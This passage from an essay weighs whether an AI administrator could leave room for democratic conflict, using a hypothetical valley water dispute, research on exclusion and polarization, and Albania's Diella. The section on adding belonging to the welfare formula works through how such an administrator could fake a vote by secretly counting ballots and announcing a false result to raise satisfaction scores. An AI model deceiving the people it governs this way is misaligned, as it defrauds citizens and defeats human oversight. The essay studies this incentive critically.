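This would be an improvement. It would meet the fourth condition, because the administrator would be admitting that the allocation was a political choice. The farmers would no longer seem bad at arithmetic. They would also have something useful that few governments give their opponents, a clear question to put to everyone else: would you pay €72 a year to keep the upper valley farmed?

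But suppose most residents would pay. If the administrator carries on, its candour makes matters worse, because it has given up its only good excuse for ignoring them. It might instead count their willingness to pay as part of the region's income and return the water. The farmers would then get what they wanted, but only because the administrator's method happened to favour them. They still couldn't challenge the method, which values a valley by what people would pay for it and so gives more influence to those with more money.

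Admitting a choice is also different from taking responsibility for it. A minister who takes responsibility accepts that she may lose her job, whereas an AI administrator that nobody can remove risks nothing by describing its choice honestly.

### An AI that only guards the rules

The best reply is that elected people could choose the goals while the AI administers the rules of the contest. It would count votes, enforce spending limits and check that new laws follow the proper procedure. An incorruptible referee might be very useful to adversaries who don't trust each other. Mouffe herself says that adversaries fight under democratic procedures that both sides accept.

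Wichers favours a similar division of labour, in which AI maps disagreements and leaves the judgement to politicians, courts and citizens. Her example is Team Mirai, a new Japanese party whose chatbot answered more than 38,000 questions from voters before the 2026 lower house election and collected over 6,000 suggestions. The party itself then decided to speak for voters who doubted the other parties' promises to cut the consumption tax, and it won 11 seats. If voters had disliked that decision, they could have rejected the party.

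But Wichers also reports that the chatbot's published code contained a list of blocked terms, which limited its responses on some issues, and that the chatbot ran on a commercial model with its own restrictions. Team Mirai may not have known about all the limits. A rule about what a chatbot will discuss can affect which conflicts voters hear about, even though it looks procedural.

An AI referee would face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose Living Valley's alliance wins the election and votes to give the farms their water back. The greenhouse owners complain that the new law violates a rule of equal treatment because it favours one kind of producer. The AI has to decide whether the law breaks the rule or merely pursues an end the greenhouse owners dislike. If it strikes the law down and nobody can overrule it, the farmers don't get their water back, even though they won the election.

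Someone must therefore be able to overrule the referee. A parliament could do so by a two-thirds majority, say, or voters could settle disputed cases in a referendum. *Democracy as a Governance Algorithm* proposes a broader requirement, that the people a system governs must be able to interrupt and reconfigure its operations. With some such power in place, the reply succeeds, and the farmers have about as much room for opposition as they would under a human government with a strong constitutional court. But AI rule then loses one of its main attractions, freedom from faction, because parties would again be fighting over what the water is for.

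## What happens to political passions when government maximizes welfare?

Suppose the region never gets a parliament that can overrule the administrator. The farmers of the upper valley receive their compensation every year and have no contest to win. According to step 4 of the agonistic objection, their attachment to the valley will persist anyway. Mouffe bases this on her theory of political passions, which draws more on psychoanalysis than on experiments.

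### What Mouffe means by passions

In *The affects of democracy*, Mouffe uses "passions" for the shared feelings that bind people into a political "we" and set it apart from a "they". She avoids "emotions" because they usually belong to individuals, and prefers "passions" partly because it sounds more violent and so suggests conflict. A farmer's grief over selling her herd is an emotion. It becomes a passion in Mouffe's sense when she and her neighbours grieve together over what people on the coast have done to "our" valley.

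Mouffe takes her account of what holds a "we" together from Sigmund Freud. He thought groups cohere through libido, the energy of love in a very broad sense, which people can direct towards a leader or a nation as well as a lover. He also thought people have aggressive instincts, and that love can unite a great many people as long as others are left over as targets for their aggression. Mouffe thinks democratic institutions can help disarm this aggression.

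Mouffe takes from Canetti the idea that people have two opposed drives, one to be distinct individuals and the other to lose themselves in a crowd. Canetti did not regard the second drive as a primitive habit that education would cure. His account of voting also explains why an honest count matters so much. Counting votes has replaced killing as the way to settle a conflict, so anyone who falsifies the count "lets death in again".

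Mouffe uses the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's idea of *jouissance*, or enjoyment, to explain why group identities last. *Jouissance* is an intense satisfaction that people may pursue even when it makes them less comfortable. The philosopher Slavoj Žižek, whom she quotes, thinks that a nation organizes its members' enjoyment through shared myths, and that they come to hate another nation when they believe it is stealing that enjoyment. The valley's harvest festival might be expensive and exhausting, and the farmers could still feel that the greenhouse owners had robbed them of it.

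Much of this is hard to test, because if any lasting identity counts as evidence of hidden enjoyment, no observation could count against the theory. But step 4 requires only the weaker claim that people care about their groups for reasons other than the benefits they receive, and don't stop caring when their other wants are satisfied. Mouffe says, for example, that voters want an identity they can value as well as policies that serve their interests, so parties have to offer both.

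### What a welfare function leaves out

A simple welfare function adds up how well an outcome satisfies each person's preferences:

*W* = *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ,

where *u*₁ is the first person's satisfaction, *u*₂ the second person's, and so on. The function takes what people want as given. Mouffe thinks politics partly forms what they want. She borrows a distinction from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza between an *affection*, the state of a body when something else acts on it, and an *affect*, the feeling that then moves the person to desire something and act. In her version, practices such as meetings and campaigns provide the affections. A farmer who joins Living Valley to protect her income may, after a year of meetings, want the valley to govern itself.

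This is a problem for the function when a policy changes who people become. Suppose residents who identify with valley farming would rate life in the region 8 out of 10 if the farms survived and 3 if they closed, while other residents would rate it 5 if the farms survived and 7 if they closed. Suppose also that 60% of the next generation will identify with valley farming if the farms survive, but only 10% if they close.

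| Whose ratings count | Average if farms survive | Average if farms close |
|---|---|---|
| The generation that grows up with the farms | **6.8** | 4.6 |
| The generation that grows up without them | 5.3 | **6.6** |

Each generation would prefer the policy that formed it. The administrator could compare the two averages, 6.8 with the farms and 6.6 without them, and keep the farms. But if only 50% of the first generation identified with the farms, its average would fall to 6.5 and the administrator would close them. Either way, it would be deciding what sort of people should live in the region. It could instead count only the preferences of people alive today, but earlier politics formed those too.

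Parliaments also shape future citizens, most obviously through schools, so this problem isn't unique to AI. "Maximize satisfaction" sounds like an instruction to serve people as they are, but it can't determine what kind of people a government should produce.

Some goods are also hard for the administrator to deliver at all. It can send the farmers water or money, but not the experience of having won the water back. The philosopher Jon Elster argued that political participation has benefits, such as self-respect, that come mainly as by-products of trying to decide something that matters. People who met only to raise their self-respect would probably fail to raise it.

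### How easily do people form groups?

In 1971, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues published experiments looking for the minimal conditions under which people favour their own group. In one of them, 48 boys aged 14 and 15 from a school in Bristol said which paintings they preferred, Klee's or Kandinsky's. The researchers then divided the boys into groups at random, but told them the groups were based on their preferences. Each boy awarded points, worth small sums of money, to other boys but not to himself, knowing only each recipient's code number and group.

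In one set of choices, the options ranged from 7 points for a member of the boy's own group and 1 for a member of the other, through 13 each, to 19 for his own group's member and 25 for the other's. A boy who wanted the most points for his group, or for everyone, should have chosen 19 and 25. But the boys leaned towards pairs that put their own group ahead, even though both groups then got fewer points. Fairness also influenced them, so few chose the most extreme option.

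Earlier experimenters had set groups of boys against each other at summer camps, where one group had to win and the other lose. Tajfel and Turner (1979) concluded from the later experiments that such open, organized conflict is often enough to make groups discriminate against each other but isn't necessary. The administrator therefore can't expect group loyalties to disappear once it has settled every conflict of interest.

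The experiments also help the administrator's defenders. If an invented taste for Klee is enough to create a loyalty, loyalties may be easy to replace, and real ones do sometimes die out. In 1745 thousands of people in Scotland took up arms for the exiled Stuart kings, but within a few generations their cause survived mostly in songs. Step 4 is therefore much easier to defend as a claim about people's need for loyalties than as one about any particular loyalty. The farmers' grandchildren will probably care about some group, even if they don't care about the valley.

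The psychologist Marilynn Brewer's theory of "optimal distinctiveness" suggests that people might care about a football club instead. She holds that people want both to belong to a group and to be different from others, and that fairly small, distinctive groups best satisfy both wants. A club can do this as well as a party can. But joining a club would not get the present farmers their water back, and people who want to change what a government does may not accept a substitute that leaves its policies unchanged. Mouffe's theory of passions better explains why people need a "we" than why that "we" has to be political.

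### Attachment without hatred

Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, argues that love of one's own group is separate from hostility to outsiders, whereas Freud thought that such love naturally went with aggression towards them. She reports a study of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, almost all of which rated themselves above every other group for qualities such as honesty and friendliness. One participant said, "we have our ways and they have their ways." If love of one's own group required hostility to others, the groups that thought best of themselves should have kept the greatest distance from the rest, but the correlation was about .00.

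With only 30 groups, this result can't rule out a modest correlation, of up to about .36 in either direction. But Brewer also has evidence from experiments like Tajfel's. When people distribute burdens instead of rewards, most of their bias disappears. They are willing to give outsiders less, but reluctant to hurt them. This supports a more favorable view of the boys in Bristol, who could deny points to the other group but could not take anything it already had.

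Brewer also describes conditions under which attachment can turn into hostility. One is perceived threat. In a South African study she cites, Black respondents who identified more strongly with their own group thought worse of Afrikaners, but not of English-speaking whites. Another is a group's belief that its moral rules are absolute and that people who live by different ones deserve contempt. Even groups that feel contempt often avoid each other instead of fighting, until some change brings them into close contact. So the farmers' loyalty to the valley could persist, as step 4 predicts, without becoming the antagonism of step 5. But the water allocation does threaten them, and an administrator that calls its objective the rational one may encourage its supporters to treat that objective as a moral absolute.

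In *Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other?*, the political theorist Arash Abizadeh (2005) goes further and denies that a collective identity needs an excluded group at all. One argument that it does comes from Hegel, who held that a person can see herself as a self only if somebody else recognizes her as one. The philosopher Charles Taylor similarly argues that people develop a sense of self only in dialogue with others. Abizadeh replies that applying these arguments to groups commits a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of the parts is true of the whole. Each resident may need other people to recognize her, but the residents can recognize one another, so it doesn't follow that the region needs another region to recognize it.

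He also accuses Mouffe of confusing Derrida's "difference", the contrast that gives a term its meaning, with the existence of an actual Other. This is a good reply to any claim, such as the one behind the constitutive outside, that an all-inclusive "we" is impossible by definition. Abizadeh admits that a shared global identity may face many obstacles. In Brewer's theory, one obstacle is that a group that includes everyone can't make its members feel distinctive. It would therefore be possible, but psychologically difficult, for an administrator to turn everybody into one happy "we".

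### What Swiss voters gain from having a say

The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer tried to measure whether people value taking part in politics for its own sake. They compared Switzerland's 26 cantons, which differ in how easily citizens can force a popular vote. Some, for example, require more signatures or allow less time to collect them. *Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (1999) used a survey in which about 6,000 residents rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10. It found that people reported considerably higher well-being where direct democracy was stronger, after allowing for other differences between them.

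People might be happier in those cantons simply because they get policies closer to what they want. To separate that benefit from the value of the process, Frey and Stutzer, in *Beyond Outcomes*, compared Swiss citizens with foreigners in the same cantons, who live with the results of the votes but can't take part. Citizens gained more from strong participation rights than foreigners did, and Frey and Stutzer attributed the difference to "procedural utility", the satisfaction people get from how a decision is made. Citizens also seemed to gain more from having the rights than from using them.

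The comparison is imperfect because foreigners differ from citizens in language and in their reasons for living where they do, and a canton's policies may favour people who can vote. Strong direct democracy is also more common in German-speaking cantons, so some of the effect could reflect a local culture that citizens share more fully than foreigners. The study suggests that people value having a say, but it doesn't show that they would turn against a government that took it away.

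### Can the administrator add belonging to the formula?

A defender of AI rule could accept all this evidence and treat it as an engineering problem. If people want to belong and to have a say, the administrator should count those wants too. It could maximize

*W* = *Y* + *bB* + *pP*,

where *Y* is the region's income, *B* and *P* are survey scores for belonging and for feeling that one has a say, and *b* and *p* convert them into euros. This is a strong reply to anyone who says that an optimizer can care only about money. The administrator would now fund the harvest festival, and might decide against closing a village school that looked inefficient under the old formula.

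Because *P* measures a feeling, the administrator can raise it with a rigged vote. Suppose the farmers want an annual vote on the water and would have an even chance of winning it. A farmers' win costs the region €36 million, so an honest vote has an expected cost of €18 million. The administrator could instead stage a lively campaign, count the votes in secret and announce a narrow win for the coast. The survey scores would be the same as after an honest vote until somebody found out. If discovery would do €100 million worth of damage to trust, the administrator does better by cheating whenever the chance of discovery is below 18%, so a system that is better at hiding what it does has less reason to hold honest votes.

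Designers can prohibit deception, but the administrator may still prefer contests that it doesn't mind losing. It could hold an honest vote among residents on the name of a reservoir. Mouffe quotes a slogan of the Indignados, Spanish anti-austerity protesters: "we have a vote but we do not have a voice". They were complaining about elections between similar parties, but the slogan would fit the reservoir vote better. Jones compares adversaries to chess players, who must each want to play and accept that they may lose, but the administrator has nothing to lose in the reservoir vote.

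If nobody ever discovered that a vote was staged, the farmers would still have a crowd to join, opponents to shout at and a count to wait for, so their passions might find an outlet. This is awkward for the agonistic objection, because a successful fraud could prevent the hostility that an honest refusal might cause. The farmers would still not have decided where the water goes, as they wanted to, though this would matter little to someone who judges governments only by how their citizens feel. If the fraud did come out, Canetti's warning about false counts would apply, and the farmers would have good reason to distrust the next result, even an honest one.

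The designers could redefine *P* so that it counted only votes the administrator had to obey. If *P* had a finite weight, the administrator would still avoid binding votes whenever the outcome might greatly reduce welfare, which is when people most want them. The designers could instead require binding votes regardless of their effect on welfare, including votes on the formula itself. That would solve the problem, but the voters would then have the final say.

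### Loving or hating an AI ruler

Freud thought that the members of a group often take the same leader as their ideal and identify with one another through this shared attachment. An AI ruler might fill the leader's role. Its lack of feelings would not prevent this, since people have been devoted to flags and constitutions, which have no feelings either.

There is better evidence about private attachment to AI than about public devotion to it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Heavier daily users reported more loneliness and emotional dependence and socialized less with other people. Participants chose how much to use it, so the chatbot may not have been the cause. Still, this kind of attachment is nearly the opposite of what Mouffe means by a passion,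 because it goes with seeing less of other people.

Private attachments can become collective ones, however. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and withdrew the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, many users protested, some of them as though they had lost a friend. Within days, the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Users with individual attachments to a chatbot now had a common demand and a common opponent in OpenAI. This shows that people will campaign to keep an AI system they like, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would become attached to one that set their taxes.

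Identifying *against* an AI ruler may be easier. Under an ordinary government, a farmer may blame the water board while a patient blames the hospital. If one administrator runs both, the two share an opponent, which Laclau thinks separate demands need in order to unite. Although such a movement could in principle include every resident and treat only the machine as its enemy, the greenhouse owners profit from the present allocation and would probably defend the administrator, so the farmers would soon have human opponents as well.

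## Does conflict turn hostile when politics excludes it?

Step 5 of the agonistic objection is the prediction that people such as the farmers of the upper valley will tend to turn hostile if politics excludes their loyalties. Researchers can test this with data on wars, elections and opinions, but all the data so far come from people governed by humans.

### Mouffe's account of the radical right

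Mouffe's main evidence is the rise of right-wing populist parties in Western Europe. *Politics and Passions* traces this rise largely to the blurring of left and right after the collapse of communism. Social democrats courted the middle classes and neglected other groups. Right-wing populists offered those groups a "we" to belong to and some hope that things could change, though Mouffe thinks the hope was false and usually came with xenophobia. The other parties condemned the populists and often refused to cooperate with them at all (a *cordon sanitaire*), which did nothing about the discontent that had produced these parties.

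Mouffe's standard cases are Austria and Belgium. Austria's conservatives and social democrats governed together from 1987 to 2000, and the populist Freedom Party's vote rose from 10% in 1986 to 27% in 1999. In Antwerp, the stronghold of the Flemish nationalist party Vlaams Blok, the established parties had shared power for decades.

Later events in both countries fit her account less well. The Freedom Party joined the government in 2000 and won only 10% in 2002, which might suggest that inclusion had weakened it. But infighting in office had also damaged the party, and after governing again from 2017 to 2019 it came first in the 2024 election with 29%. In Belgium, the other parties kept Vlaams Blok, renamed Vlaams Belang, out of the Flemish and national governments throughout. Its share of the Flemish vote still fell from 24% in 2004 to 6% in 2014, then recovered to 23% in 2024. Constant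 exclusion can't explain those swings. Mouffe could reply that many of its voters had found another outlet in the New Flemish Alliance, a nationalist party that others would govern with. That may be right, but if her theory can explain both the rise and the fall after the event, it needs a stricter test.

Votes are also a poor measure of antagonism, since someone can vote for a populist party and accept defeat when it loses. Step 5 would gain support if groups without a share of power attacked the state, or denied their opponents' rights, more often than similar groups with a share, and if their hostility rose when they lost power and fell when they regained it. Step 5 would lose support if both kinds of group behaved alike, or if excluded people mostly lost interest in politics. Mouffe expects a period of apathy before hostility breaks out, but she doesn't say how long it should last, so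 she could describe any quiet country as still in that period.

### Ethnic groups and rebellion

The best evidence for step 5 comes from civil wars. *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (Cederman, Wimmer and Min, 2010) used nearly a hundred experts to establish which ethnic groups had a share of executive power in each year from 1946 to 2005. The study covered every group that some organization claimed to represent in national politics, or that the state discriminated against. Counting each group once per year gave 29,519 group-years. In 146 cases, an armed organization began fighting the government in a group's name and the fighting killed at least 25 people in a year.

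| The group's access to power | Outbreaks per 100 group-years |
|---|---|
| Senior partner in government | 0.31 |
| Junior partner in government | 0.34 |
| Power in its own region only | 0.24 |
| No power at either level | 0.60 |
| Active discrimination by the state | 0.93 |
| Region declared independent | 3.99 |

Overall, the rate of rebellion was 0.66 for groups excluded from central power and 0.23 for included groups. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of exclusion. Some included groups had the state more or less to themselves, so by definition they could not rebel against it, and the excluded groups contain separatists, who had often left central politics by choice. Without these two kinds of group, the rates are 0.57 for excluded groups and 0.33 for included ones. But large groups rebel more often than small ones, and poor countries have more rebellions than rich ones. After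 allowing for such differences and leaving out the groups that dominated the state, Cederman and his colleagues found that excluded groups were about three times as likely to rebel as included ones. A recent loss of power multiplied the risk by about five.

This is close to what step 5 predicts, since an armed rebellion is clearly a conflict between enemies rather than adversaries. But it doesn't prove that exclusion causes rebellion. The researchers recorded each group's status before the fighting began, so they did not count exclusion imposed as punishment for rebelling, but they could not rule out that governments had excluded groups they expected to rebel. Excluded groups may also miss out on public jobs, fair trials and police protection, and the data can't show how much of their anger is about having no say.

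Rebellion is also rare, with no new outbreak in more than 99 of every 100 group-years of exclusion. In a companion study of whole countries, Wimmer, Cederman and Min confirmed that states which exclude large parts of the population face more rebellions, but they also found more violent infighting in divided states where many rival elites shared power.

### What happens to people who lose elections

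Most people who lose in politics have only lost an election, and the political scientist Christopher Anderson has spent much of his career studying why they accept it. In 1997 he and Christine Guillory compared eleven European democracies and found that supporters of losing parties were less satisfied with how democracy worked than supporters of winning ones. The gap was smaller in countries whose institutions gave losers more influence. Anderson and four colleagues developed the argument in *Losers' Consent* (2005). With Silvia Mendes, he later used surveys from seventeen democracies to show that losers were readier to protest than winners, and that the difference was larger in new democracies than in old ones.

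People in older democracies may tolerate defeat better because they have seen losing parties return to power. This would support the idea that the chance of replacing the winner helps keep opponents from becoming enemies. But people can be dissatisfied and protest while still treating their opponents as adversaries, so the research on losers shows that institutions affect how well people tolerate defeat, not that defeat turns them against the political order.

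Other voters feel they have lost before the election starts, because the main parties have become too similar. Spoon and Klüver (2019), in *What explains mainstream party decline across Europe?*, tested this with more than 100,000 individual vote choices from 30 elections in 16 European countries between 2001 and 2013. They used party manifestos to place the mainstream parties on a left–right scale and measured how far apart they were. When the parties were closer together, their voters were more likely to switch to a party outside the mainstream.

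This is good evidence for part of Mouffe's account, but much weaker evidence for her claim about hostility. Of the voters who switched, 36% chose communist parties, 26% green parties and 13% nationalist ones. Mouffe could hardly regard a former social democrat who votes Green as a sign of returning antagonism. That voter found a real alternative on the ballot and chose it, which is how adversarial politics should work. The data end in 2013, before some of the radical right's largest gains, so the nationalists' share might be higher today.

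### Do clearer alternatives make people hate each other more?

Mouffe wants parties to offer clearly different programmes. Studies of *affective polarization*, the dislike that supporters of one party feel for other parties and their supporters, suggest that this has a drawback. Researchers usually measure affective polarization by asking people to rate how much they like or dislike each party.

*How Ideology Fuels Affective Polarization* (Rogowski and Sutherland, 2015) reports a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of Americans. The further apart two politicians were ideologically, the more respondents' feelings about them diverged, especially among those with strong ideological commitments or a keen interest in politics. Biographical information about the politicians largely offset the effect.

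In another American experiment from 2016, described on LSE's blog (LSE, 2017), some people read about a candidate from the other party who was an "extreme ideologue". Democrats rated such a Republican 2.23 points lower on a 10-point scale. They also rated the Republican Party 7.3 points lower on a 100-point scale, a drop about a third as large relative to the scale. Republicans rated a very liberal Democrat 1.81 points lower out of 10 and the Democratic Party 3.8 points lower out of 100. Reading about an extreme opponent therefore made people dislike the other side more, but the effect was much larger for the candidate than for the party.

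*Beyond Observational Relationships* (Gidron, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in ten countries that invited some respondents to discuss debates over economic or cultural issues. The paper concludes that policy disputes cause affective polarization, with immigration an especially strong trigger among people on the right. However, the experiment prompted people to think about existing disputes without moving the parties closer together or further apart, so it can't show what would happen if parties took Mouffe's advice.

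Mouffe asks adversaries to accept each other's right to take part, not to like each other, so how much these findings count against her depends on whether people who dislike their opponents also want to deny them that right. David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood experimentally changed how much Americans disliked the other party and found no corresponding change in their support for democratic norms. Bundi, Krejcova and colleagues likewise say in *When Affective Polarization Fails* that evidence from countries with several parties contradicts the usual assumption that dislike erodes tolerance. Dislike therefore seems to be a poor measure of antagonism, which weakens this evidence against Mouffe and would also weaken any evidence for her that relied on the same measure.

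### Being shut out and being far apart

The two bodies of research seem to conflict only if disagreement and exclusion are the same thing. Opponents disagree to the extent that they want different things, and some of them are excluded if they have no lawful way to get what they want. Finland's conservatives and the Left Alliance disagreed about a great deal but sat in the same government from 1999 to 2003. Two ethnic groups may want much the same schools and roads while only one of them has any power. Disagreement could therefore make people dislike each other, and exclusion could make them more likely to fight.

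One comparative study comes close to separating the two. Gidron, Adams and Horne, in *Who Dislikes Whom?*, used surveys from 81 elections in 20 Western democracies between 1996 and 2017 to see how each party's supporters rated every other party. On a scale where 10 is the greatest dislike, two parties that stood 17 points further apart on a left–right scale from −100 to 100 could expect about 0.54 points more dislike. If the two parties governed together, dislike was about 0.87 points lower than if one governed and the other was in opposition. By this estimate, sharing a government did as much for the supporters' feelings as moving the parties 27 points closer together:

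17 × 0.87 / 0.54 ≈ 27.

Parties also choose their coalition partners, probably ones their supporters already tolerate. Allowing for policy differences removes only part of that problem. *The Way we Were*, by the same three researchers, Horne, Adams and Gidron, reports that warm feelings between coalition partners last long after the coalition ends. This suggests that working together leaves some lasting goodwill, though old partners may also have had more in common than their policies show.

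Their results for the radical right fit step 5 less well. Supporters of other parties disliked radical right parties about 1.5 points more than differences over economics and culture, or the parties' absence from coalitions, could explain. Radical right supporters disliked other parties only 0.3 to 0.5 points more than expected. If exclusion made people hostile, radical right supporters should have been at least as hostile to other parties as those parties' supporters were to the radical right.

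Exclusion may instead make insiders more hostile to outsiders. Russo and Schulze Brock (2026), in *Mainstream partisans' affective response to (non) cooperation with populist radical right parties*, used surveys from several countries and a Dutch panel survey of the same people over time. Mainstream voters disliked the radical right more when their parties excluded it. Cooperation reduced the dislike, even among left-wing voters whose own parties were not involved. Across countries, only formal coalitions had a clear effect, but in the Netherlands an informal arrangement also reduced the dislike for a time.

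However, *Partisan affect and political tolerance in the context of shifting norms* (2025) found no evidence in four cases that a *cordon sanitaire* changed how voters responded to signals about possible coalitions. If Russo and Schulze Brock are nevertheless right, their results support step 3 of the objection better than step 5, because they suggest that people come to think worse of opponents whom their leaders treat as illegitimate.

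Country-level comparisons also give some support to the view that exclusion matters separately from distance. Gidron, Adams and Horne's *How Ideology, Economics and Institutions Shape Affective Polarization in Democratic Polities* found more dislike in countries with majoritarian institutions, which tend to give the winning side most of the power, and in countries with high unemployment and inequality. With only 20 countries, it is hard to be sure which of these factors matters.

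None of these studies fully separates the effect of exclusion from the effect of how far apart the groups' demands are. A party in opposition at the time of a survey may win the next election, so comparing it with a governing party doesn't measure lasting exclusion. Cederman and his colleagues did measure lasting exclusion, but not the distance between the groups' demands. Groups with radical demands may be more likely both to be excluded and to rebel.

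A better test would compare parties that barely win enough votes to enter parliament with parties that narrowly miss. These parties should be similar apart from their seats, so ideology would be unlikely to explain a lasting difference in their supporters' willingness to accept election results. But researchers would have to follow the same people through several elections, because missing out once is an ordinary defeat rather than exclusion.

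### Would people react to an AI administrator in the same way?

Step 5 is too strong if it means that excluded people usually turn violent or come to hate their opponents. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that lasting exclusion makes violent conflict more likely, especially soon after a group loses power. That risk is still serious for a government that intends to exclude its opponents permanently.

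An AI administrator with final say would take power from every party and movement that had ever governed. Cederman and his colleagues think that leaders who have recently lost power can use their followers' resentment to mobilize them to regain it. Many politicians would be in that position on the administrator's first day. Losing parties in a democracy can tell their supporters to wait for the next election, but after the handover no party could honestly say that.

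There are good reasons, however, to doubt that the comparison applies to an AI. In the theory behind the civil-war study, groups rebel to escape rule by ethnic "others", who are expected to favour their own people. An AI administrator has no relatives or ethnic group to favour. If it excludes everyone equally, no group suffers the humiliation of seeing another group in the offices it used to hold. This is probably the best reason to expect less hostility under an AI than under a rival faction. It would be much weaker if one group kept coming out ahead, as the greenhouse owners do, or if people saw the administrator as a tool of the company that built it.

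Armed rebellion also depends on opportunity. It is less common in rich countries, although excluded groups there still rebel about three times as often as included ones. An administrator that made everybody richer and ran a capable police force might face hardly any rebellions. But people can hate a government they have no chance of overthrowing, so the absence of rebellion would not disprove step 5.

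The defender's most attractive reply is that people will forgive exclusion if the administrator governs well. Vanagt and Kollberg give this some support in *Coalition governments reduce partisan animosity — but only if they perform well*. Using surveys from 43 elections in 15 Western democracies, they found that governing together reduced dislike between coalition partners' supporters only among voters who thought the government was doing a good job. Those voters also saw the partners as closer ideologically. However, people who already like a government may judge its performance more kindly.

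But these voters had a party in the government and could feel that its successes were partly theirs. The farmers have no such share in the administrator's success, and they don't think it is succeeding. Vanagt and Kollberg found preliminary evidence that good performance helps less when a coalition's members are ideologically far apart, perhaps because they want different things from a government.

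The civil-war data suggest that regional autonomy is a more practical way to reduce the risk. Groups with power in their own region but none at the centre started rebellions at a rate of 0.24 per 100 group-years, less than half the rate of groups with no power at either level. Their rate was also slightly lower than that of junior partners in government, but this comparison rests on only 13 rebellions by the regional groups and 18 by the junior partners. Governments may grant autonomy mainly to groups they already trust, so autonomy itself may not explain the lower rates. If the pattern still held under AI rule, the administrator could make the upper valley less dangerous by giving its residents the final say over the valley's water.

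## How have people fought automated government so far?

No state is known to have given an AI final say, but several governments have automated parts of their work and met resistance. Albania has made the boldest claims for a machine in government, while England, the Netherlands and Australia have used cruder systems that affected far more people.

### A minister with no interests

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for Information Society, or AKSHI, developed it with Microsoft. On 11 September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a member of his new cabinet. According to The Journal's *Albania appoints 'corruption-free' AI-generated 'minister' to oversee public tenders*, the plan was that Diella would make all decisions on public tenders and that the tenders would be "100% corruption-free".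 Firstpost reported that Rama planned to transfer the awarding of contracts from the ministries "step-by-step". He had a strong motive to reduce corruption, because it is one of the main obstacles to Albania joining the European Union, which it hopes to do by 2030.

Diella's legal position was much more modest. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. The decree on the new cabinet did not list Diella as a minister and made Rama responsible for the system.

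On 18 September the government played parliament a three-minute speech by the avatar, a woman in folk costume. "I have no personal ambition or interests either," the avatar said (Semini, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, 2025). In another passage, which ended "my loyalty is mathematical", it said it had no relatives to favour and no friends to reward with contracts (El País, *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate*, 2026).

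This is an almost pure claim to be free of faction. But it came from Rama's government, which commissioned the avatar and played the speech, and Rama leads a political party. The speech also included a warning, quoted in WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025), that "the real danger to constitutions has never been machines" but the decisions of people in power. The opposition could have agreed and applied the warning to Rama, who held power.

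Opposition members banged on their desks until the speaker ended the session after 25 minutes. They then boycotted the vote on the government's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament. Some of their anger was about Diella, which they called unconstitutional. They asked whom the police would arrest if it helped a fraud, "the programmer?" But many also disputed the May election result. Artan Fuga, a communications professor, told DW that Rama had used the avatar as a distraction, so that the opposition "found itself debating an avatar" instead of the government's programme. If so, Diella damaged adversarial politics before it had decided anything, though the opposition also helped to end the debate.

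### Arrests, a lawsuit and protests about other things

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption court placed AKSHI's director and her deputy under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), prosecutors had charged the two women by August 2026 but had not indicted them, and Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders.

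The case shows why a machine's lack of greed is a weak guarantee against corruption, though it doesn't show that Diella is corrupt. Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, had already warned that officials could use a system nobody can audit to hide collusion, by altering its code or training data.

The actor Anila Bisha brought a different complaint, about the use of her personal data rather than any decision made by the AI. Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that she signed a contract in December 2024 letting the government use her face and voice for the e-Albania assistant for one year. She was watching Rama's presentation with her family when she learned that she had become a minister. She is suing the government, AKSHI, a private company and Rama for €1 million, and has asked the court to suspend the use of her image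 in the meantime. The government says her claim has no basis.

Albanians also protested in large numbers in 2026, but over corruption and a planned luxury resort rather than government by AI. In January, after opposition parties called protests, demonstrators threw petrol bombs at Rama's office. More protests followed in February, and Digi24 reports that the crowds demanded his resignation. The background was a series of corruption cases, including one against the deputy prime minister, who denies the accusations. The large daily protests of June were about the resort, on the coast, which Digital Journal's *Albanian PM rallies support as Trump-linked resort row festers* (2026) links to Ivanka Trump and Jared Kushner. In November the opposition leader Sali Berisha called for a mass protest against the 2027 budget. An engineer at the January protests carried a placard reading "The fish rots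 from the head," though he did also say that AI was no panacea.

### What does Diella decide?

As of November 2026, Diella does not appear to decide who wins any public contract. Rama has said that his government is delegating only rapid data processing to it, not final decisions. In January 2026, Diella was helping people apply for public services online, according to a New York Times report relayed by Antena 3. By May, Rama was saying that experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications and that building the procurement system could begin. In September, the head of the procurement agency still described the project as "in development", according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* in Uruguay's El País.

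According to Antena 3, experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations wrote in December 2025 that Diella, the AI minister, had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. That seems doubtful, because no one had built the system by then.

On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new model of centralized procurement. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes a plan in which AI analyses risks and prepares documents, while Diella manages a virtual file on each company so that bidders no longer have to collect their own paperwork. Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on some procurement processes. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* quotes his hope that people would come to believe that there are "rightful winners and deserving losers". He promised that anyone with concerns could check the process by hand.

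Regarding losing bidders as "deserving losers" is mostly harmless in procurement, because rival bidders are competitors rather than adversaries, although it sounds like the attitude that step 3 of the agonistic objection warns about. The people with a political grievance are those who think the money for a road should go to a hospital, or that local firms should get preference. Like the farmers who appealed against the water allocation, they would gain nothing from checking the scores.

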